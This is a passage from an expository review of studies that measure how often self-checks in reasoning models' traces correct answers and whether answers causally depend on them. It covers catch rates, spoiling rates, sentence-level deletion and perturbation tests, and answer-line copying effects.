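The mix of processes changed little when each step was a sentence instead of a paragraph. Deductive reasoning rose the most, by 6.15 points, because a long derivation in one paragraph became several deductive sentences. Organising information, which models tend to do over a whole paragraph, fell the most, by 3.34 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that paragraphs are a reasonable compromise, since sentences cost 1.63 times as much to label.

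This is good evidence that a rough inventory of what R1 writes does not depend much on whether its traces are split into sentences or paragraphs. However, the two units were close in size. R1's paragraphs averaged 1.63 sentences, so many must be single sentences, while a block between two candidate answers can be many times longer. More than a quarter of the paragraphs in these 100 traces mixed two or more kinds of process, so a paragraph that contains a check will sometimes contain other work too.

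More importantly, the comparison tests labels, not causal effect. A label describes what a sentence appears to be doing, which doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. A paragraph of self-checking usually divides into sentences of self-checking, but their effects can differ from the paragraph's. In the multiplication example, all six sentences could reasonably be labelled "checking", yet the paragraph has an effect of 0.75 and five of its sentences have almost none.

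Most of the reflection that Chen and colleagues found in R1 was self-monitoring, in which the model checks its work for errors. R1 seldom identified why an attempt had failed. In one exception, it found that a triangle with an area of 81 could not contain a quadrilateral with an area of 288. It traced the error to coordinates it had taken from code meant only for drawing the figure, and started again.

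Chen and colleagues measured correction over a much larger unit, the whole stretch of checking after a model's first answer. In this stretch, R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, all by changing only the formatting. QwQ, another open-weight reasoning model, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. These counts compare the answers before and after the entire stretch, so they do not depend on how the text within it is divided into steps. They also exclude errors that a model caught before it gave its first answer.

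In a further experiment, they took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to work out what had caused the error, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. This led to the right answer in 43 cases (69%), so the models were often able to solve these problems. It is less clear how much the richer reflection helped, because all the original runs had failed and some might have succeeded on a plain second attempt.

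The pattern may also be changing with newer models. In MiniMax-M2, unlike in the earlier models, self-monitoring was more common in traces that ended in a correct answer. M2's traces averaged 431 paragraphs, compared with 139 for R1. Part of that gap could come from layout, since a model that leaves more blank lines has more paragraphs for the same amount of text.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small causal test on ten questions. They replaced a step with an incompatible one and had the model rewrite the rest of the trace, repeating this to measure how often it then failed. A step scored high if replacing it usually led to a wrong answer. The average score rose from 0.41 in the original traces to 0.88 after they pruned the less necessary steps. Some of this rise was inevitable, because pruning removes low-scoring steps. Redundancy may explain more of it, because once one of two duplicate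 calculations is removed, the other becomes necessary. A step's score therefore depends on which other steps are in the trace, as well as on how the trace is divided into steps.

### Causal scores at more than one size

No study seems to measure the causal effect of the same checks at two or more step sizes, though one may exist. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) removes stretches that make up 10% or 20% of a trace and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one, but each stretch may contain several checks or none.

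The nearest thing to a comparison of cuts is Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They train models to write shorter traces by penalising steps that bring the right answer no closer. Their steps are chunks of about 350 tokens, extended to the next line break, with at most 25 chunks in a trace. (Above 8,750 tokens the chunks therefore have to grow.) After each chunk k they compute ℓ_k, the average log-probability of the tokens in the right answer. The chunk's credit is

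Δ_k = max(0, ℓ_k − max_{j<k} ℓ_j)

so a chunk earns credit only if it takes the right answer to a new high.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using several different cuts and then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Cut used in training | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Tokens, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 79.3% | 1,319 | 21.3% | 4,128 |
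| Line breaks | 84.4% | 1,450 | 22.5% | 4,307 |
| Words such as "wait" | 85.7% | 1,788 | 23.3% | 5,306 |
| Chunks of about 350 tokens | 86.5% | 1,597 | 23.3% | 4,627 |

Chunk size also affected the results. With chunks of 150 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.6%. On AIME 2024, increasing the chunk size from 350 to 650 tokens lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 29.0% and lengthened the traces from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens.

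Li and colleagues think that sentence scores are less reliable because they break the reasoning into fragments. The results fit this explanation. If most sentences in a useful passage score near zero, as five of the six did in the multiplication example, a penalty on low scores will teach the model to leave out necessary work. But the results are accuracies after training, which also depend on how the penalty acts on short and long steps, so they do not show how the credit for a given check changes when the reasoning is divided differently.

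Li and colleagues tested the scores on 570 traces with correct answers by removing a step late in the trace and letting the model continue from there. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when the removed step had a high score, by 5.5 when they chose it at random and by 1.3 when it had a low score. The steps they compared were similar in position and length, so a difference in size cannot explain the result. These findings support the scores for chunks of the size they used, but don't show whether scores for single sentences would work as well.

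Under their formula, even the total credit can depend on how the trace is divided into chunks. The credits sum to the highest value of ℓ at the end of any chunk, minus the starting value. To illustrate with plain probabilities, suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in the middle of a chunk and falls back to 0.6 by the end. With smaller steps, the peak would be counted and the total would be 0.6, while the single chunk would give 0.3. For the total to be the same however the trace is divided, falls must count as well as rises.

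### Choosing and reporting a step size

A study of checks should report its results for at least two step sizes, such as single sentences and the whole check. With early answering, scoring the whole check takes almost no extra work, because the score is the last probability minus the first and the researcher has already measured both. Deletion tests need new runs, because the effects of removing individual sentences don't determine the effect of removing the whole check.

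The larger step should run from the self-verification phrase until the model turns to a different claim or tries a new approach. If the check has no such phrase, the step can begin where the model returns to the earlier result. Fixed rules will sometimes miss where a step ends, so it helps to have a person review a sample of the boundaries.

A report that gives the share of inert steps should also give the total change and the typical length of a step in tokens. A reader told only that 83% of a check's sentences were inert could miss that the check raised the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.95. Another option is to score each check by its strongest sentence. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does something similar for conversations, giving each turn the highest score of any sentence in it. In the multiplication example, this method gives 0.74, close to the true total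 of 0.75. It works less well when the effect is spread over many sentences. If ten sentences each add 0.075, the total is also 0.75, but the check scores only 0.075.

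## Counting how often a check changes the answer

The simplest way to test a check requires only the finished trace and the right answer. A researcher lists the candidate answers in the order they appear and sees whether they change. If a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes 398, then 408, then 408 again, the change from 398 to 408 counts as a correction and the second 408 as a repetition.

### Listing the answers

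Kang and colleagues applied this test to eight open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics problems. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four at each of the 83 problems in the AMC, another American competition, and one at each of the 675 problems in Olympiad Bench and the 500 in MATH-500. That makes 3,427 traces per model, 56% of them from the 60 AIME problems.

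To find the candidate answers, another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace with its lines numbered. It recorded every line that answered the question or came within one trivial step of doing so. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of a number and a line gives 7,000,456, the model records 456. It was told not to solve the problem or judge the answers. A separate program compared each candidate with the known answer.

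Four people reviewed 426 of the recorded candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted 94%. They saw only lines the extractor had picked, so the 94% does not measure how many candidates the extractor missed. Changing the extractor's model or instructions had little effect on where the first candidate appeared in a trace.

Two neighbouring candidates can relate to each other in five ways:

| Transition | Example for 17 × 24 | Label |
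|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 408, 408 | confirmatory |
| Wrong, then the same wrong answer | 398, 398 | confirmatory |
| Wrong, then right | 398, 408 | corrective |
| Wrong, then a different wrong answer | 398, 418 | neither |
| Right, then wrong | 408, 398 | neither |

The confirmatory share of more than 90% mentioned earlier held for all eight models, and corrective transitions mostly made up less than 2%.

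Some of the confirmatory transitions probably contain no check. The extractor had to record an answer every time the model stated it, so "the product is 408" followed on the next line by "therefore, the answer is 408" counts as confirming a correct answer. If such restatements are common, the share of real checks that confirm an answer is lower than the published figure.

The text after the first candidate answer took up as much as 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, averaged over the five problem sets. Writing more did not bring a larger gain. Magistral-Small wrote an average of 6,477 tokens after its first candidate and gained 3.0 points, while gpt-oss-20b wrote 1,005 and gained 3.1.

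The models also returned to their answers more often on easier problems. Qwen3-8B gave 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500, where 92.2% of its first answers were right, and 3.7 on AIME 2025, where 67.9% were right.

### Rare corrections can still help

It is tempting to conclude that checks which so rarely change an answer are useless, but this does not follow. Suppose a model makes 1,000 checks, 900 of them on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

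| Answer before the check | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 909 | 91 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 checks, 18 (1.8%) were corrective. Only 100 of the checks had an error to correct, so the catch rate was 18%. The checks also changed 9 right answers to wrong ones. The number of right answers therefore rose from 900 to 909, a net gain of 0.9 percentage points.

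In general,

corrective share = w × c

net gain = w × c − (1 − w) × s

where w is the share of checked answers that are wrong, c is the catch rate, and s is the share of right answers that the checks spoil. In the example, w is 0.10, c is 0.18 and s is 0.01.

The corrective share cannot exceed w. Even a perfect checker, which corrected all 100 errors and made no correct answer wrong, would confirm the original answer in 90% of checks. A high confirmatory share could therefore come from a good checker that has few errors to catch or from a bad one that misses most of them.

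The net gain is sensitive to how often checks make right answers wrong, because so many answers are right to begin with. If checks did this to 2% of the right answers instead of 1%, they would correct 18 answers and spoil 18, for no net gain.

### Catch rates on mathematics problems

To compute a catch rate, one needs to know how many of the checked answers were wrong. The shares of confirmatory and corrective transitions quoted above are not enough, but Kang and colleagues also give the accuracy of the first and final answers. These set a lower limit on the share of wrong first answers that the model went on to correct:

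c ≥ (final − first) / (1 − first)

The true share is higher if the model also spoiled some right answers along the way.

Qwen3-8B got 81.2% of its first answers right and 84.7% of its final ones. So 18.8% of its first answers were wrong, and it corrected at least 19% of them (3.5/18.8). For the other seven models, this lower limit ranges from 7% to 17%. These rates cover everything a model wrote after its first answer, which often included several checks.

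The limit varies widely between problem sets. For Qwen3-8B, it is 9% on AIME 2025 but 67% on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%. Slips on easy problems may be easier to catch, but extractor mistakes could also explain part of the difference. Only 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 counted as wrong, and the human reviewers rejected about 6% of the candidates they saw. If the extractor misreads a correct first answer, the model will seem to correct an error it never made. Formatting can have a similar effect, as it did in the R1 corrections that Chen and colleagues counted.

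A second estimate comes from an early-stopping experiment, in which Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect a candidate answer in Qwen3-8B's trace and end the reasoning as soon as one appeared. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B then scored 94.4%, compared with 92.2% for its first candidates. Using 94.4% as the starting point reduces the lower limit from 67% to 54%, still much higher than on AIME 2025.

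In the experiment, skipping these checks by stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, averaged over the five sets. This increased the number of wrong answers by about a quarter. The detector probably caused some of this loss. On AIME 2025, stopping lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, although the text after the first candidate had raised it by only 2.9.

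Kang and colleagues then added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether checking was likely to help. If so, the reasoning continued to the third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on average, from 1.4 points on MATH-500 to 5.0 on AIME 2025. The savings may be worthwhile for someone who can accept a few more errors, but the drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the idea that the checks do nothing.

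### What models learn from traces with more checks

Training on traces full of later checks improves a model, which is puzzling if those checks add so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace off at each of its first six candidate answers in turn and had the model that wrote it give a final answer from there. The final answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

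This gave them six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Longer traces use up the tokens faster, so the set cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on the set with the most checks gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the set with the fewest. Better first answers contributed 3.75 points and later checks 0.3. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, 2.65 of them from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. Their first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later checks grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

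Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more checks show a model more ways to solve the same problem. Another possibility is that the models learned to check intermediate results before giving a first answer, which would improve that answer. The models used about as many tokens to reach their first answer whichever set they had trained on, which counts against this explanation, but they could have done more checking and less of something else.

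Kang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to correct errors from examples. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong answer and another in which it only confirmed right ones. They built five training sets, with corrective traces for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the problems. For each trained model, they measured how often a right candidate answer followed a wrong one, which directly measures the catch rate.

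The Llama models caught between 5.0% and 5.9% of errors, and the Qwen models caught between 3.6% and 4.6%. These rates did not rise with the share of corrective traces in training. Without any such traces, the Llama model still caught 5.0% and the Qwen model 4.1%. Restatements lower these rates too, since repeating a wrong answer on the next line counts as a missed error.

### Checks before the first answer

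A count of candidate answers misses any error that a model catches before its first answer, such as a minus sign that it drops in one line and restores two lines later. *Self-Verification Dilemma* covers these earlier checks by using GPT-5 to label every line of traces from four open-weight models on mathematics problems. Often about a third of the lines or more were reflective. GPT-5 then divided the reflective lines into "rechecks", which test a result already stated in the trace, and "rethinks", which change the strategy and may be valuable even if they test nothing. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of the reflective lines, with larger shares on the easier problem sets.

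About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory, so roughly 5% to 15% corrected something. That is several times the share that Kang and colleagues found for complete answers. But Kang and colleagues compared each answer with a known solution, while GPT-5 had to judge from the text whether a check had revealed a real mistake.

No catch rate follows from the 85% to 95%, because the study does not report how many of the rechecked results were wrong.

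The share can also depend on how a study collects its checks. *Self-Verification Dilemma* gathered about 10,000 checks from older competition problems for a method that suppresses unnecessary ones. GPT-5 labelled about 30% of these as finding or correcting an error. This time it judged a passage around each check, and the researchers discarded the cases it could not decide. Either choice, or the different problems, could have raised the share.

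*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable account of early checks. It covers 1,260 traces from three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, working on competition mathematics, university-level science questions and debating topics. The researchers divided the traces into sentences and parts of sentences, and used language models to label what each part did and how it related to earlier ones. The reasoning models checked intermediate results an average of 19.1 times per trace and complete answers 6.1 times. A count that begins at the first answer may therefore miss most of a model's checks.

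When the model checked an intermediate result and explicitly corrected an earlier step, the original step was right 64% of the time and its replacement was right 84% of the time. The replacements were also more likely to be used in deriving a correct final answer (20% versus 5%).

Lee and colleagues included a check only if the model had contradicted or corrected something, so their result leaves out every error that a check missed. Suppose a model makes 1,000 local checks and explicitly corrects a step in 50 of them. At the published percentages, 32 of those 50 steps were right before the correction and 42 were right after it. The percentages would be the same whether the other 950 checks had missed ten errors or three hundred. The rise from 64% to 84% therefore shows that explicit corrections tend to be improvements, but not how often a check finds an error.

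Of the steps the model corrected, 64% were already right. In some cases, the model may have replaced one right statement with another, for example when changing the method. The share of right steps rose by 20 percentage points after correction, so the model must have replaced at least 56% of the wrong steps with right ones. These figures depend on the judgment of another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which decided whether each step was correct after reading only the earlier steps connected to it.

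Lee and colleagues also looked at comments such as "looks good" or "I am not sure". On the mathematics and science questions, 78.1% of the reasoning models' steps with a positive comment were right, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those with a negative one. The comments therefore carry some information, but discarding every step with a negative comment would throw away many right ones.

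Many corrections of intermediate steps could not have changed the final answer. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps did not contribute to any final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.

### Traces that change course

Another approach is to compare the accuracy of traces that change course with that of traces that do not. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with more than a million traces. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model with the same kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, and collected traces throughout training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player frees a car by sliding other vehicles out of its way.

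A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "hold on", and the model materially revised its earlier work by rejecting an idea, changing its method or answer, or resolving a contradiction. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o judged whether the traces that had one also contained a material revision. Unclear cases counted as having no shift. On MATH-500, GPT-4o's labels agreed well with the majority view of human annotators (kappa of 0.79).

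By this rule, 6.31% of the traces contained a shift. This figure is not comparable with the share of corrective checks in the other studies, because the rule excludes checks that confirm a result and includes changes of method that test nothing.

For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of the traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 16.44% of those without one. Most of this gap comes from mixing the three tasks. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, with or without a shift, and these supplied about 83% of its traces with shifts. The results for MATH-500 alone are more informative:

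| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

Shifts are more likely on hard problems, which explains part of the gap. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the 1.5-billion-parameter model's attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points. The raw gap was 7.4 points in the fifth of traces where the model was most uncertain about its next words, compared with 22.9 points in the rest.

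They conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction. The data fit the first claim well, but the second is harder to establish by comparing traces. A model may change course because an attempt is going badly, in which case attempts with a shift will be less accurate even if the shifts help. Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts at a problem have gone wrong, and the model changes course in 10 of these and recovers in 3. Accuracy is then 30% with a shift (3 of 10) and 67% without one (60 of 90), almost the same as for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the shifts have raised the number of right answers from 60 to 63.

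These models also had little room to recover from errors, because their instructions for mathematics limited them to 750 tokens, while reasoning models often write several thousand. Under matching instructions, only 54.3% of R1's traces without a shift were correct, although a later version of R1 scored 98.4% on the same problems in the study by Kang and colleagues. The results can't safely be applied to reasoning models writing at their usual length.

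### Outside mathematics

The crossword results were less clear. Traces with a shift were right 20.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for those without one, but among attempts at the same clue, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also made the model answer every question a second time, after adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." They report how many answers changed in each direction, so one can work out how many wrong answers the second attempt corrected and how many right ones it spoiled. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt without the instruction too.

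*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026; not the DeepSeek team) used 400 rebuses, puzzles in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for words. In one, the letters M and A sit inside a large E, so "M, A in E" gives "Maine". Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then wrote that it should sound the clue out carefully and reached "Maine". In the next sentence it wrote "Let us reconsider" and repeated the answer for the same reason.

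The eleven models in that study included GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which is unusual in this field. However, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 ran with thinking switched off and wrote their reasoning in the response on request, so their results may not hold for their hidden reasoning traces.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task. Each had to supply trick questions for a psychological test without copying questions already in it. Every question needed an obvious wrong answer and one right answer. Three language models judged the results. Each of the eight models was then told which of its questions had failed and tried to replace them, usually after explaining what had gone wrong.

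The following rates come from these studies and the figures for mathematics. The crossword, rebus and second-attempt rates are based on published counts, and the rebus row pools all eleven models.

| Study and task | What came between the two answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, two fine-tuned models, mathematics | Text up to the next candidate | 3.6–5.9% | not given |
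| Kang and colleagues, eight reasoning models, mathematics | All text after the first answer | at least 7–19% | not given |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, mathematics | A second attempt on instruction | 23% | 23% |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, crosswords | A second attempt on instruction | 7% | 62% |
| Guo and colleagues, rebuses | All text after the first preferred answer | 7% | 4% |
| Weatherhead and colleagues, test questions | A new attempt at failed questions only | about 27% | none possible |

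The rates are not directly comparable because the models and the opportunities for correction differ. Still, the crossword row shows why a catch rate should be reported with a spoiling rate. The second attempt spoiled most of the right answers but raised accuracy slightly, from 9.7% to 10.2%, because about nine in ten of the first answers were wrong. A model that started with mostly right answers would become much less accurate at the same rates.

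The rebus figure combines models with very different correction rates. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 8 of 258. The comparison includes only traces in which the model clearly preferred one answer and then kept reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only 44 of 400 traces met that condition.

Guo and colleagues also examined where corrections fail. Models often detected a conflict between their answer and a clue, but in 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where they did, no effective revision followed. A revision counted as effective if the model adopted it and it improved the answer, the use of clues or the fit between them. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 it found.

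In a small follow-up, Guo and colleagues removed a model's earlier reasoning in cases where it had noticed a conflict but held a wrong answer. The model still saw the puzzle and a standard note on the clues and the conflict. Without its earlier reasoning, Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer in 9.1% of 44 cases, down from 47.7%, but its share of right answers rose only from 11.4% to 15.9%. It usually replaced one wrong answer with another, so a simple count of changed answers could overstate how often checking succeeds.

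Unlike a model checking its own trace, the test-writing models knew which questions had failed. With this help, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But when a new attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original in 85% of cases, compared with the 75% that Weatherhead and colleagues would expect by chance. Asking for a replacement without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice the models prepared for themselves, so a good part of the improvement may come from having another try. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly wrote that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same justification.

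## Altering or removing a check to see whether the answer depends on it

To test whether a check affects the answer, researchers change the trace and see whether the model's answer changes too. Comparing the answers before and after the check isn't enough, because a model that writes 398, then "wait", then 408 might have reached 408 without the check. A check that leaves 408 unchanged might have kept the model from abandoning a right answer, or done nothing. Researchers can alter the numbers in a sentence, delete the sentence, or go back to the point before it and let the model write something else. These tests often give different results for the same kind of sentence.

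### Altering the numbers in a sentence

Zhao and colleagues give each sentence a True-Thinking Score. To compute it, they add a random offset of 1 to 3, in either direction, to the numbers in the sentence. They then apply early answering right after that sentence, with the cue "The final result is", and measure the probability of y*, the model's answer after its complete trace. Since y* may be wrong, the score measures how much a sentence influences the model's answer, not whether the sentence improves that answer.

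They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier text as the model wrote it and once after altering the numbers throughout the earlier text:

necessity = P(y* | earlier text intact, sentence intact) − P(y* | earlier text intact, sentence altered)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier text altered, sentence intact) − P(y* | earlier text altered, sentence altered)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

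The score is based on the absolute value of the effect, so a sentence that pushes the model away from y* can score as high as one that pushes it towards y*.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a model has found that 17 × 24 is 408 and then checks it by adding 340 and 68. With the earlier text intact, the probability of 408 is 0.98 if the check is intact and 0.97 if it is altered. The necessity is therefore 0.01, because the model can still take 408 from the earlier line. With the earlier numbers altered, the probability is 0.45 with the intact check and 0.15 with the altered one, so the sufficiency is 0.30. The score is (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. A test of necessity alone would have made this check look almost useless because it duplicates earlier work. In real traces, Zhao and colleagues found that the two terms often differed widely for the same sentence.

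When a sentence contains no numbers, Zhao and colleagues delete it instead of altering it. The model has to answer immediately after a bare self-verification phrase such as "Wait, let me re-check that", so it never gets to do the check. Such a phrase will therefore nearly always score close to zero, however good the check that followed it in the original trace.

### Results and two decorative checks

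On problems from MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's sentences scored 0.005 or less and so counted as decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had a smaller share of decorative sentences, but Kimi-K2.6 had a larger share than Nemotron3-Super-120B despite having about eight times as many parameters.

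A few sentences had most of the influence. In traces on AIME problems from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the average sentence scored about 0.03. Only 6.4% of sentences scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7.

Most of the low-scoring sentences were calculations, but some were checks. Zhao and colleagues identified the checks by cues such as "verify" and "sanity check", so their labels have the same weaknesses as word lists. They also sorted only the low-scoring sentences by type, so their results don't show what share of all checks scored low.

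One of their decorative checks comes from a problem about a square with sides of 10 inches. Cutting a triangle off each corner leaves an octagon with equal sides, and the model has to find their length. It works out 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142, and rounds to 4.14. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculates with √2 to eight decimal places, gets 4.1421356 and rounds to 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

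A decorative check can still contain work: this one recomputes the result to more decimal places, which could have changed the rounding. The low score also doesn't show what would have happened if the first result had been wrong. With the earlier numbers altered, the model may have reached 4.14 with or without the check, perhaps by solving the problem again from the question. Or it may have followed the altered numbers both times, ignoring a correct check. The difference between the two probabilities is near zero in either case, but the check would have failed to correct an error only in the second. Zhao and colleagues found cases of this second kind, and by changing the model's activations they got it to follow up to about half of the correct checks it had ignored.

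The other example is less convincing. Nemotron3-Nano simplifies an expression to cot x and then checks the result by working through the same fractions again. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion. But the earlier text already ended in "cot x", and changing only the numbers in that text leaves "cot x" in place. The model could therefore have copied the answer from the earlier text in both halves of the test.

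Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to shorten traces. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B, the model kept most of its accuracy. Removing high-scoring sentences lowered it quickly. They then trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces:

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
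| MATH | 88% | 88% | 732 | 488 |
| GSM8K | 76% | 87% | 349 | 279 |

On MATH, the model used a third fewer tokens. (The abstract reports a 66% reduction, but 66% is about the share of tokens that remained.) Pruning is a stronger test of redundancy than altering one sentence, because it may also remove that sentence's duplicates. But the model could still read the high-scoring sentences. If a low-scoring "wait" had led the model to write one of them, removing the "wait" afterwards would not undo its effect.

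### Deleting sentences

Deletion requires only the model's answer, so it can be used on the many commercial models whose makers do not give access to probabilities. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* covers 16 commercial and open-weight models on up to six tasks, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from a model's explanation and recorded how often the answer changed. They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still gave the original answer. The table gives the results for six of the models on judging whether a film review is positive or negative and on solving GSM8K word problems.

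| Model | Reviews: deletion changes answer | Reviews: one sentence is enough | GSM8K: deletion changes answer | GSM8K: one sentence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
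| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models' answers depend on their reasoning steps, as in o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, while most other models write explanations that have little effect on their answers.

The o4-mini figures are questionable. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that ignored the single sentence and guessed would match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time, so it either gave the opposite label almost every time or, more plausibly, often gave no label that the program could read. Missing labels could also count as changed answers in the deletion test and inflate the 88.3%. Another weakness in the argument about training is that the paper puts Grok-4's reasoning mode in the group without reinforcement learning because of how the model behaves,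 although xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model.

Kimi-K2.5 would be a striking case of redundancy if its scores without written steps were reliable. It solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with steps and 2% without them, yet deleting any one step hardly ever changed its answer. But when asked for a direct answer on the film reviews, it was right only 3% of the time, and it still got almost none right when the researchers made the format instructions clearer. They take this as proof that the model cannot work without steps, but a score so far below guessing looks more like a failure to produce a usable answer.

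These results provide little evidence about checks in particular. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' raw traces, so the sentences deleted for those models came from explanations in the visible response. These explanations are short and probably contain few checks.

Deleting a check leaves the rest of the text in place, often including the answer. The paper opens with an 11-step medical explanation that includes a raised count of one type of white blood cell in step 3 and the most likely diagnosis in step 11. Across 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. But if step 11 remains, a model only needs to match the diagnosis given there to one of the options.

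### When the answer is already on the page

A stated answer can distort such a test by making the last steps of a solution seem more important than they are. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K questions with written solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24", and put errors into the first, middle or last third of each solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, while errors elsewhere had almost no effect. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the working, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

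In another experiment, Garcia varied the working and the answer line separately. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right answer this often, with 300 problems in each cell:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

The model did much better with incorrect working and a correct answer line than with correct working and a wrong answer line. In a similar test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer line every time, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces did so 98% of the time. The effect was weaker in most of the larger models. Qwen3-14B followed the wrong answer line 48% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time.

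Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step, so it had rarely settled on an answer before it started writing. The working mattered much less when the model read a finished solution. A test that gives a model a finished trace can therefore miss steps that the model needed when it wrote them.

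Checks are especially prone to this problem because the answer is stated before a confirmatory check and usually after it too. Zhao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by cutting off the later text and altering the earlier numbers. But their sufficiency test can err in the other direction. Once the earlier numbers are wrong, the sentence "So the product is 408" gives the model a right answer to copy, so that sentence could score highly without containing any computation. A researcher could separate copying from recomputation by altering a check's working while keeping its stated result, and then doing the reverse, as Garcia did with whole solutions.

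Garcia recommends that studies of this kind confirm that the model cannot answer from the question alone, record where the solution states the answer, and test errors in the beginning, middle and end separately. The experiments used mostly short solutions and models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in long traces from current reasoning models is uncertain.

### Letting the model write the rest again

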